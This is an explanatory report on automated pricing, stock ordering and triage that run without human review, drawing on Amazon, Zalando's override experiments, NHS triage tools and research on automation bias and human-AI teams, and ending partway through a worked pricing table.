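# Automated decisions without human review in pricing, stock ordering and emergency triage

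## Decisions that machines now make without review

An automated decision takes effect without a person approving that particular case. Such decisions predate the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies have used software to recommend or set prices for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer apprehension grows as retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*. The use of machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to past records so that it can predict new cases, is newer, and so is the willingness of some organisations to let the result take effect without anyone checking it first.

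Automated decisions without human review are most widespread in commerce, where software sets prices and orders stock. Health services have been more cautious about triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, though some now let software send a patient to a service or book an appointment. The deployer is the organisation that uses such a system to make its decisions, and is often not the developer that built it. A reviewer is a person who sees a proposed decision before it takes effect and may change it. An override replaces the system's decision with one made by a person.

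### The steps of an automated decision

TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*, describes how people used to order stock at Amazon. A vendor manager responsible for Tide worked out how much detergent each Amazon warehouse needed, when it had to arrive and what Amazon would pay, then negotiated with the manufacturer and placed the order.

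Stock-ordering software uses past sales, current warehouse stock and delivery times. A model predicts from these how many bottles customers will want before the next delivery, say 400. A separate rule turns the prediction into an order, for instance by subtracting the 150 bottles already in the warehouse and adding a reserve of 60 in case the forecast is low, which gives 310. The system sends that order to the supplier. Sales over the following weeks are recorded as the outcome, and developers later include them in the data used to retrain the model. Software that sets prices or triage levels follows similar steps, with different data and rules.

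| Step | Price | Stock order | Triage level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Past sales, competitors' prices, unsold stock | Past sales, stock in hand, delivery times | The patient's answers, sometimes the medical record |
| Prediction | Sales at each possible price | Demand until the next delivery | How serious the condition is likely to be |
| Choice | The price that best serves the firm's aim | A quantity | An urgency level and a suitable service |
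| Action | The new price appears | The order goes to the supplier | The patient receives a booking, a referral or advice |
| Recorded outcome | Units sold at that price | Units sold and left over | Later diagnosis or treatment, if anyone links the records |
| Retraining | On the new sales | On the new sales | In a separate update, if at all |

The triage column differs most in its last row. UK healthcare does not currently use devices that keep learning while in service, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a study of England's National Health Service (NHS). Some triage systems have no learned model and only follow rules that clinicians wrote, so a decision can be fully automated without machine learning.

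### Three arrangements of human involvement

Deployers involve people in these decisions in three ways. Under case-by-case approval, nothing happens until a reviewer accepts the proposal. Under supervision, the decision takes effect by default while a person watches and can intervene. In the third arrangement, people write the rules, set the limits and read the weekly totals, but nobody sees individual cases. This report counts decisions under the last two arrangements as automated.

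Supervision can mean that a manager sees every order and can change it with one click, or that the manager must first write a justification and get a superior to sign it. Amazon's retail business moved from something like the first arrangement to something like the second within a few years.

In 2012 Amazon's senior managers began to examine whether people needed to do the forecasting, pricing and purchasing. Ralf Herbrich, who joined as director of machine learning that November, told Kantrowitz that textbook methods worked on perhaps 100 or 1,000 products, while Amazon had 20 million. The methods worked for goods that sold in volume but failed on those that sold sporadically. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those Amazon's staff had achieved. When the forecasts were good enough, Amazon added them as advice to the software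 that vendor managers used every day.

In 2015 the project took the name Hands off the Wheel. Senior managers soon set targets for the percentage of retail employees' actions that should run without human intervention. Overriding the system gradually became harder. According to *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, managers could at first change an order easily. If a brand told them about an advertising campaign, they raised the quantity to meet demand that the algorithm did not expect. Later, anyone who overrode the system had to justify it, and the push to automate made staff reluctant to try. TheWrap adds that some interventions needed a category manager's approval.

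Nearly all of this information comes from people who worked at Amazon, as does the evidence that automating these decisions was a good idea. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Bloomberg "It's a better model", and told Kantrowitz that buyers lost the freedom to decide what to order before a big holiday. Neither account includes an error rate for the forecasts or the overrides. This omission matters because, in the case of the advertising campaign, the manager knew something that was not in the data. Discouraging overrides helps only if it prevents more bad changes than good ones. Amazon says it automated tasks so that it could reassign people to new products, and denies that the purpose was to eliminate jobs.

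### Prices with and without approval

Jason Liberty, chief executive of the cruise company Royal Caribbean Group, said at an industry forum in September 2025 that the group manages about 15 million price points a day and that AI now drives more than 90% of them, PhocusWire reported. He said a couple of hundred revenue managers used to head this work. In *Royal Caribbean’s CEO is using AI to predict how many hamburgers*, Brady (2026) reports that Liberty put the automated share at 90% and said the pricing staff had moved to other roles within pricing. Neither article includes independent confirmation, and "AI-driven" could still mean that someone approves prices in batches.

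If 200 managers shared 15 million prices, each would have 75,000 a day, or more than two a second through an eight-hour shift. Reuters Events' *How Royal Caribbean pricing tactics are setting sail with AI* gave a lower figure for 2019, about 4.5 million price points for Royal Caribbean International, one of the group's cruise lines, which was then starting to automate. Split among 200 managers, that is still more than 22,000 each. People can handle such numbers only by setting rules for whole groups of cabins and sailings, so managers probably never approved prices one by one. The software took over the setting of prices in bulk.

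By contrast, the American retail chain Walmart says its price updates are "still people led" in *How the Shelf Got Smarter and Our Jobs Got Easier* (2026), a statement about the digital labels replacing paper price tags in its shops. Shop staff review and push approved changes through a secure system, typically outside shopping hours. A store carries more than 120,000 items and receives thousands of price updates a week, which is still few enough for people to review.

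Shop staff release prices that a person or system elsewhere has chosen. Walmart's *Low prices. Quality goods. Always* explains that the labels display prices a centralised pricing process has already approved, and that machine learning supports pricing decisions. Walmart does not state in either source whether a person in the central process examines each proposed price, or how often that person changes one. Its practice counts as case-by-case approval only on the company's own account, and the important part of that approval is not public.

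It is unclear how common each arrangement is among retailers. In a survey of more than 2,200 business leaders by the consulting firm Simon-Kucher, cited by the Los Angeles Times, 28% said they used AI for "real-time price optimization", but that answer does not show whether anyone approves the prices. Grocers are under less pressure than a cruise line to drop human approval of prices, because they typically update their electronic labels on a regular schedule, often weekly.

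### How far triage has gone

Hospital emergency departments mostly use triage software to advise a nurse. Health Education England describes one such product, eTriage. An arriving patient enters symptoms on a tablet, and the software places the patient in the record system by clinical priority. A nurse then reviews the information, and the patient goes to the appropriate department.

Triage software more often acts alone outside hospitals. NHS 111 online, a website for people in England with an urgent health problem, opened in late 2017, according to *A multimethod study of NHS 111 online* (2023). According to the NHS, the user picks one of about 120 topics, answers questions about the main symptom and is then told what to do, which may be to look after themselves at home, see a pharmacist, contact a family doctor (a general practitioner, or GP) or go to an emergency department. Some users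 are offered a call from a nurse, but nobody can request one. The telephone line uses the same algorithm, but over half of its callers speak to a clinician, according to NHS England's *About NHS 111*. An online user whose answers lead to self-care may have no contact with a clinician. The system follows fixed rules, so identical answers lead to identical advice.

Smart Triage, which the British company Rapid Health sells to GP practices, also books the appointment. The patient answers questions, the software assesses how urgent the case is and what type of care it needs, and the patient picks a slot. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, a scheme that promotes new products within the health service, describes it as the UK's only fully autonomous system of its kind, operating without manual intervention from staff or clinicians. Rapid Health's *Service Definition* (2026) describes the automation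 more cautiously, as running within clinical logic that the company defines and governs. A practice can choose which type of appointment an outcome leads to, but it cannot change the clinical assessment.

The best evidence of triage without human review in practice comes from one surgery, the Groves Medical Centre in New Malden. *AI-powered triage boosts patient access* (Griffiths, 2024) reports an NHS-funded evaluation by the firm Unity Insights, covering October 2023 to February 2024. The system allocated 91% of appointments without any action by staff or clinicians. Waits for pre-bookable appointments fell from 11 days to three, and the share of patients booked for the same day fell from 62% to 19%. These before-and-after figures cover access and workload. They do not measure under-triage, the assignment of a lower urgency than the condition requires, and a count of it would be useful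 given the sharp fall in same-day bookings.

By early 2026, more than 200 practices and practice networks, with about three million patients, used Smart Triage, according to Digital Health News' *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. A second supplier now offers *GP Triage* (2026) to the NHS, which also sets the urgency and destination of requests without a clinician sorting every one.

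Shaw and colleagues, by contrast, write that final decisions in AI triage remain subject to human review and that fully automated systems are not widespread in the NHS. Their claim about spread is plausible, since 200 practices are a small minority in England, but their claim about review is hard to reconcile with the 91% at New Malden. They may not count Smart Triage as AI triage because it uses predefined clinical logic, and they were writing before their own study of the suppliers on the market. Most likely, triage without review exists in English general practice on a modest scale, for people requesting appointments rather than those arriving at an emergency department.

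In July 2026 the NHS announced that AI triage in its patient app would reach more than 200,000 people within 12 months and all users by April 2028. The tool either directs patients to a service or gives clinicians the information to prioritise them, according to EIN Presswire's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*. UKNIP's *Health Secretary Defends NHS AI Triage Rollout to 200000 Patients* reports that clinicians will review all of the tool's advice during the trial and can override it. Neither article makes clear whether that review will continue once the tool is open to every user.

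### Why deployers remove review

Carmelo Insalaco, chief executive of Rapid Health, which sells Smart Triage, bases his case for automated triage on the volume of requests. In Digital Health News' *Smart Triage shines and sets Rapid Health apart from competitors* (2024), he argues that an online form opens a new and unrestricted channel, so demand rises, and each form still leaves work for someone at the practice. West Byfleet Health Centre, a customer, gives a similar account on its *Smart Triage* page, which says a GP previously had to spend part of each day reviewing requests instead of seeing patients. Digital Health News' *Midlands GP surgery reduces ‘8am rush’ through online triage* (2024) reports that one larger practice, in Sutton Coldfield, put more than 20,000 requests through the system in five months, or more than 130 a day.

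Review also ties decisions to reviewers' working hours. Healthdirect, Australia's public health information service, found that 69% of encounters with its AI symptom checker took place outside business hours (*AI triage works, sending people to the right care, Healthdirect finds*, The Medical Republic). Without review, a patient who writes at midnight gets an answer at once instead of waiting for a reviewer to come on duty. Amazon's argument against review was cost. Kwon recalled expensive employees spending much of their time on work that the company thought software should do. But the savings can be smaller than they look. Shaw and colleagues warn that digital systems in health care often save effort at one stage and create more at a later one.

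They also mention consistency, meaning that patients with the same complaint could be given the same urgency regardless of clinician or town. However, a fault in one supplier's clinical logic affects every practice that uses it, whereas two hundred receptionists make different mistakes. Practices also cannot fix the fault themselves if they are unable to change the logic.

The risk a deployer takes by giving up review depends on what happens after a wrong decision. A wrong price is easier to undo than a wrong stock order or triage decision. The firm can change the price for the next customer within minutes and refund the last one. It can spot the error in its sales figures within days for goods that sell quickly, but later for a cruise that sells over many months. The firm bears the loss when the price is too low, but when it is too high, some customers overpay and others go elsewhere.

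A firm can reverse a stock order until the supplier ships it. After that, someone has to store the goods or sell them off cheaply. The firm learns of the error only after the delivery time and some weeks of sales have passed. It bears most of the cost, which gives it a reason to find the fault.

In triage, those conditions are worse in every respect. Delayed treatment may cause permanent harm. A patient sent home by the software may recover, go to another hospital or die without the outcome being reported back to the system. Patients bear the consequences of errors, while the organisation that deployed the software keeps the savings. Designers can compensate by building caution into the rules, and Shaw and colleagues note that systems such as NHS 111 may direct patients to a higher level of care when information is limited. This over-triage, which assigns patients a higher urgency than their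 condition requires, shifts part of the burden to emergency departments and the other patients waiting there.

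## Measuring what the human reviewer adds

A reviewer is worth keeping if review improves decisions by more than the reviewer's time costs. Deployers seldom have the records to check this. When a manager cuts a coat from 80 to 60 euros and it sells out, the sales figures do not show how many would have sold at 80. Comparing overridden products with the rest does not help either, because managers choose unusual products to override. A deployer can measure the effect of review by letting reviewers propose overrides, blocking a random share of them, and comparing the results of the blocked and allowed overrides.

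### Zalando's two experiments

Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, did this twice. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report the results in a working paper, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. Three of the four authors worked for the company.

The pricing system was live, and its discounts applied by default. Each week it forecast demand and chose a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country to maximize profit at a given revenue target. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, saw these discounts and could increase them. A pricing manager in each country then approved the changes in batches that could contain thousands of products, checking only the overall level of discounts. Overrides made up about 7% of daily prices and accounted for about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

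The first experiment ran for 15 days and covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, Zalando included only overrides that it expected to do badly, which it predicted with a measure it already used elsewhere in the business. For each product, the software estimated the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. The researchers ranked the overrides by the difference, and the bottom half went into the experiment.

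The researchers then sorted the products into clusters of similar items and randomly assigned whole clusters to one of two groups, so that shoppers would be less likely to switch from a product in one group to a close substitute in the other. The managers' discounts took effect in the first group, while the algorithm's prices stayed in place in the second. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not adjust their behaviour to it.

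The second experiment ran for 13 days in eight countries and covered 650,000 products, the whole range on sale. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treated group, whatever its predicted quality.

The table shows the effect of blocking overrides in each experiment, with 95% intervals in brackets (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the paper's standard error).

| Products | Price | Revenue | Profit |
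|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: overrides predicted to do badly | +35.7% | −60.3% (−64.0 to −56.6) | +236.5% (+178 to +295) |
| Second experiment: whole range | −0.3% | −3.7% (−8.4 to +1.0) | −3.6% (−9.1 to +1.9) |
| Second experiment: products with an override | +15.4% | −38.1% (−46.3 to −29.9) | −12.7% (−29.4 to +4.0) |
| Of these, overrides ranked in the lower half | +14.9% | −20.9% (−27.8 to −14.0) | +10.5% (−8.9 to +29.9) |
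| Of these, overrides ranked in the upper half | +15.5% | −51.2% (−61.8 to −40.6) | −32.1% (−53.7 to −10.5) |

Huelden and colleagues give the two main price rises as about 30% and 14%, because they read differences in logarithms as percentages. The table shows the converted percentages.

In the first experiment, blocking the managers' discounts cut revenue by more than half but raised profit by 237%. That percentage needs careful interpretation because it is relative to a small base, the profit these products would have made with the overrides in place. The base was small because half the sample would have made a profit and the other half a loss, which partly cancelled out. The ranking also worked within this group of poor overrides, as the gain from blocking was 58% smaller for the better-ranked half than for the worse-ranked half.

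The second experiment is harder to interpret. Huelden and colleagues summarise it as showing that blocking all overrides reduces revenue and has no significant effect on profit, but the fall in revenue is clear only for products that had an override. Across the whole range, the interval for the change in revenue includes zero, which is unsurprising because managers had overridden only about 7% of the prices. The number of items sold did fall significantly across the range, by 5.5%.

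A deployer learns more from splitting the overrides by predicted quality than from either average. Blocking the better half cut profit on those products by about a third. Blocking the worse half may have raised profit, but the interval runs from a 9% loss to a 30% gain. The second experiment therefore provides the evidence that good overrides make money, but the evidence that bad ones lose money comes mainly from the first.

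The 12.7% fall in profit also depends on an adjustment for a gap that existed before the experiment, when the treated products with overrides were already about 22% less profitable than the untreated ones. Chance could explain that gap. Without the adjustment, the fall would be about 30%, so the managers' overrides as a whole may have been worth more than the table suggests.

Blocking a discount also leaves coats in the warehouse that may need a deeper discount at the end of the season. Two weeks was too short to show whether that happened in either experiment.

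### What people know that the model does not

Zalando's category managers follow trends that are hard to turn into data and can move faster than the sales records. Amazon's vendor managers had a similar advantage when they knew of an upcoming advertising campaign. Zalando's managers also override the algorithm only where they see room to improve on it.

Zalando limits how far the software may change a price in one week and how large a discount it may set, because its forecasts are less reliable for prices far from those it has tried. Managers can exceed these limits, and Huelden and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between good and bad overrides. When a manager is confident in a deeper cut and the forecast also indicates that it would be profitable, the company can make a cut that it would not let the software make alone. This would also explain how a forecast that doesn't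 use what the manager knows can still identify the manager's better decisions.

A retailer of replacement car parts ran a similar test on a tool that flagged parts for removal from particular shops. Merchants could override the tool and keep the parts. For each part, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of shops and the merchants in the rest. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

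Despite the overall loss, the merchants did better than the tool on parts in the growth stage, when sales are still rising. They did worse on mature and declining parts. The evidence for the growth-stage gain is also stronger, since the gain is significant at the 1% level in all of the study's robustness checks, while the overall loss is significant only at the 10% level in several of them.

A likely reason is that a growing product has a short sales history, which gives a model little to learn from. A merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age when its brakes wear out. Once the brake parts have sold for years, the records contain most of what the merchant knows, and the merchant's judgement mainly adds error. A deployer could therefore send new products to a person and let the tool decide on old ones.

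### Why people override good decisions

A Zalando category manager proposes the same discount for a product in every country where the company sells it, while the algorithm sets a separate price for each country. Uniform discounts save the manager a lot of work, but a discount that sells off boots in one country may needlessly reduce margin in another. In both experiments, prices varied more between countries once Zalando blocked the overrides, which confirms that the managers had been reducing the variation. The experiments do not separate the cost of this habit from that of other mistakes.

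Another cause is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's output even when it is the better guide. In interviews, category managers told the researchers that they distrusted the algorithm partly because they could not see how it reached its prices. Distrust can be justified when the manager has information the software lacks, but it can also come from overconfidence, and the manager may be unable to tell the difference.

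The Spanish fashion chain Zara introduced a system that recommended clearance prices to a manager in each country. It raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that managers often ignored it after the full launch in 2010. Out of habit, they kept setting prices by how long the stock would last, although the system's goal was revenue. In countries where Zara owned the shops, each extra week needed to sell the stock made managers 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommendation.

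In the same countries, a heavier workload also raised that probability, by 6.8% for each additional price to set. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency the other way, leaving more to the system when they had more to do. Neither group's behaviour suggests that reviewers looked more closely at each price when they had more work.

Zara first showed managers the revenue measure that the system maximised, which made no significant difference. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good. With both in place, franchise managers followed the system 9.5 percentage points more often, from a starting level of 46.4%.

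People may also be more willing to use a system if they can override it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), laboratory participants played competing firms and could hand their pricing to an algorithm. Between 45% and 86% did so, depending on the conditions, and significantly more did when they could override the algorithm's decisions.

### Accepting wrong advice

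Reviewers can also fail by agreeing with the system too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and to discount information that contradicts it. A reviewer who approves everything adds cost without changing any decision, and gives the deployer the false impression that someone is checking.

In a test with mammograms, wrong suggestions from an AI system greatly reduced radiologists' accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 cases, each with a suggested rating from the system, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

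Training people about AI does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received sound suggestions and others suggestions with serious errors inserted. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot and that those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower. The trial's report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, stresses that using the chatbot was voluntary. Both this trial and the mammogram test studied advice given to a person under test conditions.

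The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and when they held more favourable views of AI. Amazon's rule that staff must justify an override adds this kind of work, so on this evidence it will deter some necessary overrides.

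The evidence is more mixed than these cases suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about and had no stake in. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The mammogram result is an important exception, since those radiologists were doing something close to their daily work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that findings on time pressure also conflict. Some studies found that people relied more on the system when hurried, and others found that they relied on it less. A deployer has to test its own staff rather than assume either result.

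Warnings about particular cases may help reviewers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional ChatGPT advice, half of it seriously wrong. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other AI models produced the ratings, so part of the improvement came from a second automated opinion. The physicians also faced far more wrong advice than a usable system would give, and warnings may have a different effect when they are rare.

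### When people and AI do better together

Overriding an AI too often or too rarely can make a human-AI team perform worse than its better member. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, so the results mostly concern AI systems that advise.

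The review expresses each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 lower than the better of the two working alone (0.07 to 0.39). For tasks that required a choice among fixed options, as setting a triage level does, the shortfall was 0.27.

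Comparing staff who use AI with staff who work without it shows whether the AI helps them. A company deciding whether to keep a human reviewer needs to compare the reviewer and AI together with the AI alone. Studies that leave out this second comparison can make review look valuable even when all the improvement comes from the software.

People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

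One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI, while those who are poor at it override the AI when it is right.

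Later AI systems have not changed the general pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects included the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the authors checked only 30 at each stage. The older review is more relevant to pricing and stock ordering because the newer one excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids.

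The shortfall can arise when people do not make full use of better advice, as happened in a medical trial. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than they did.

Dividing a task between people and AI may work better than having a person check all of the work. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided tasks this way had better results, but other features of those experiments could explain the difference. The 2024 review found only three experiments that had fixed such a division in advance, too few to tell whether it helps.

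Feedback may also help reviewers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found tentative evidence that people and AI worked together better when participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Pricing managers see their sales within days, though not what the algorithm's price would have earned. A triage nurse may never hear what happened to a patient, which makes it hard to learn which suggestions to distrust.

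### Calculating the value of review

A deployer that has measured its overrides can put the results into one sum:

Weekly value = (improved decisions × average gain) − (worsened decisions × average loss) − (decisions reviewed × cost of each review)

Suppose a retailer's system sets 10,000 prices a week and staff review all of them. Their changes add 6 euros of profit on each of 400 prices (2,400 euros in total) and lose 5 euros on each of 300 others (1,500 euros). Reviewing costs 0.20 euros per price, or 2,000 euros, so the retailer loses a net 1,100 euros a week by having staff review the prices.

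More than half of these overrides are improvements, and together they earn 900 euros before the cost of review. That does not cover the cost, because staff spend most of their time on the 9,300 prices they leave unchanged. Review would break even if it cost 0.09 euros per price.

The retailer could instead review fewer prices. If it can pick out 2,000 prices that account for half of the good overrides and half of the bad ones, it gains 1,200 euros, loses 750 and spends 400 on review, for a net gain of 50 euros a week. A prediction like Zalando's, which also filters out bad overrides, would increase the net gain.

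If a reviewer catches one mistake a year that would have cost 100,000 euros, that is worth about 1,923 euros a week. Full review then moves from a weekly loss of 1,100 euros to a weekly gain of about 823. It would break even with one such catch every 21 months. The selective scheme gets this benefit only if the dangerous price is among the 2,000 that staff see.

The sum leaves out how overrides affect the model's training. A manager who changes a price also changes the sales records on which developers retrain the model. The consulting firm CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a summary of research by Maxime Cohen and colleagues, describes a framework in which early overrides are useful mainly because they improve what the algorithm learns, and later ones mainly when they correct its errors. A reviewer could therefore lose money in the first months and still be worth having.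 But biased overrides can damage the model as well as the price.

Reviewers may also need time to get used to the role. In *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, a field experiment at a pharmacy chain, store managers who were given authority over prices started to use it only after two months. A two-week trial would have captured almost none of their effect on prices.

### Average results and rare disasters

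Experiments like Zalando's measure the everyday value of review well because everyday overrides are plentiful, but they provide very little evidence about a mistake that happens once a year. A 13-day experiment has about a 1 in 28 chance of including it, and even then it may fall in the group where researchers can learn nothing from it about the reviewer. Analysts also trim extreme values to steady their averages, as the car-parts study did in one of its checks, which removes these rare mistakes from the data. Observing rare errors directly usually takes far more decisions than a short trial can supply.

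Removing review can improve average results and still raise the risk of disaster. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in radiology and bail decisions, it may be right to keep human reviewers even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided that the reviewers reduce the number of very serious errors. They propose weighting each kind of error by its expected harm. In triage, that would mean giving a missed heart attack far more weight than an unnecessary appointment, although choosing the weights is as much a moral judgement as a calculation.

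The possibility of a disaster counts in favor of human review only if a reviewer would stop it. Someone who has approved thousands of sound prices may also approve an absurd one, and a person watching a fast system may notice a problem too late to intervene. Reviewers can also cause disasters, for example by misplacing a decimal point. A fixed rule that rejects any price below cost would catch some of the same mistakes at almost no expense, so the reviewer should get credit only for catching those that the rule misses.

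A deployer can measure part of this by planting known errors among the cases that reviewers see, much as the mammogram researchers did, and counting how many they catch. The deployer has to estimate how often real disasters occur from past incidents, including those at other companies, and that estimate will remain rough. In the example above, suppose one mistake costing 100,000 euros gets past every fixed rule each year. Full review then pays for itself only if staff catch such mistakes more than 57% of the time. By comparison, the very experienced radiologists got 45.5% of cases right when they were given wrong suggestions.

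## Setting prices from estimated demand

Whether a manager's override helps depends partly on how good the software's price was. To choose a price, the software must forecast how many units customers would buy at prices the firm is not charging now. Past sales often predict this poorly because firms rarely change prices at random.

### From forecast to price

Many online retailers split pricing into two stages. A forecasting model estimates sales at several candidate prices, and then a program called an optimiser searches for the best combination of those prices. Zalando works this way, and *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (Kunz, Birr and colleagues, 2023) describes its forecasting model. The model predicts weekly demand for each product at 15 discount levels, from 0% to 70% in steps of five percentage points. It covers 26 weeks and 14 countries, so one run can produce about 5.5 billion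 forecasts. The inputs include each product's past sales, discounts and stock, as well as its brand, type and undiscounted price.

Suppose a retailer has 80 coats left, with a full price of 100 euros each. It has already paid for them, so the purchase cost no longer affects the choice of price. Packing and delivery cost 10 euros per sale, and the retailer expects each coat it doesn't sell now to earn 40 euros of profit later in the season.

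| Discount | Price | Forecast demand | Units sold | Profit now | Value of unsold coats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10 | 10 | 900 | 2,800 | 3,700 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | 20 | 1,400 | 2,400 | 3,800 |
| 40% | 60 | 40 | 40 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 60% | 40 | 100 | 80 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |

The optimiser chooses the 20% discount. The deeper discounts earn more now, but they use up coats that would bring in more later. At 60% off, the retailer also runs out of stock, so 20 of the 100 interested customers leave without a coat.

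*High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar calculation for Zalando's sales events, such as Black Friday. The calculation also accounts for tax and returned clothes, and managers can give revenue extra weight. If each euro of revenue counts for an additional 50 cents, the 40% discount in the example scores higher than the 20% discount, at 4,800 to 4,600.

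Outside sales events the problem is larger, because the optimiser plans each product's discounts over many weeks and in all countries together. Li, Simchi-Levi and colleagues explain in *Large-Scale Price Optimization for an Online Fashion Retailer* (2022) that the countries share one stock and that Zalando serves customers in the order they arrive. A deep discount in one country can use up coats that customers in another would have bought at full price.

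Zalando chooses discounts by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether a coat gets the 20% discount. Streeck, Gellert and colleagues (2024), in *Tricks from the Trade for Large-Scale Markdown Pricing*, report that it covers about 500,000 products, with up to 10,000 variables for each. Managers also set targets for whole countries, such as an average discount, which tie all the products together. The optimiser applies a penalty for missing a target. With the penalty fixed, it can solve each product separately in less than 10 seconds, then adjust the penalty and solve them all again. A run over the full range takes up to a few hours on about 1,000 processor cores, which is not long enough to complete the search, so a final step picks one of the solutions already found for each product, balancing profit against missed targets.

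The limits on discounts and weekly price changes described earlier also apply. Streeck and colleagues write that, at this scale, human oversight cannot be guaranteed and key operational questions are fully automated. But when the two override experiments took place, category managers could override the software's prices. In the sales-event system, managers compare several sets of discounts and choose a balance between revenue and later profit, rather than examining hundreds of thousands of prices one by one.

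Birr and colleagues compared the sales-event system with Zalando's earlier mix of software, manual discounts and rules of thumb. In 23 tests across 12 countries in 2023 and 2024, the new system raised profit by 6% (95% interval 0.8% to 11.0%), with no clear change in revenue. Nearly all the researchers worked for Zalando. Each test lasted 10 days or less, which was too short to show how the discounts affected later sales.

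An optimiser can also make a forecasting error worse, because it picks the price with the highest forecast profit, which may be the price where the forecast is most exaggerated. In a simulation, Birr and colleagues trained two models that differed only in how training penalised errors. Their forecasts were about equally accurate. With one model, the optimiser's prices were forecast to earn 115% of the immediate profit that a perfect forecast would have produced, but they earned 93%. With the other, the figures were 94% and 92%. However, the optimiser was maximising long-term profit, and on that measure both models came within 0.04% of the perfect forecast. The exaggeration would therefore have harmed a manager's budget more than the firm's long-term profit.

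### The best price and the cost of a wrong estimate

Price elasticity is the percentage fall in quantity sold when the price rises by one per cent. Economists usually write it with a minus sign, omitted here. If the elasticity e is the same at every price, the quantity sold at price p is k × p^(−e), where k sets the overall level of demand. Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2023) derive this formula in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*. With an elasticity of 3, doubling the price cuts sales to an eighth.

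If each unit costs the firm c, its profit is

Profit = (p − c) × k × p^(−e)

Profit is highest where a tiny change in price no longer alters it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k × p^(−e) − e × (p − c) × k × p^(−e−1) = 0

Dividing both sides by k × p^(−e−1) leaves p = e × (p − c), and rearranging this gives the best price:

p = c × e / (e − 1)

With a unit cost of 6 euros and an elasticity of 3, the most profitable price is 9 euros. Raising it by 1% would bring in 9 cents more per unit but lose 3% of sales. Each lost sale costs 3 euros of margin, which averages 9 cents per unit of original sales, so the firm gains nothing from a small change in either direction.

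If the firm wrongly estimates the elasticity at 1.5, the formula gives a price of 18 euros. The next table shows the results of several estimates when the true elasticity is 3 and the firm would sell 1,000 units at 9 euros.

| Estimated elasticity | Price set | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66.00 | 2.5 | 152 |
| 1.5 | 18.00 | 125 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 12.00 | 422 | 2,531 |
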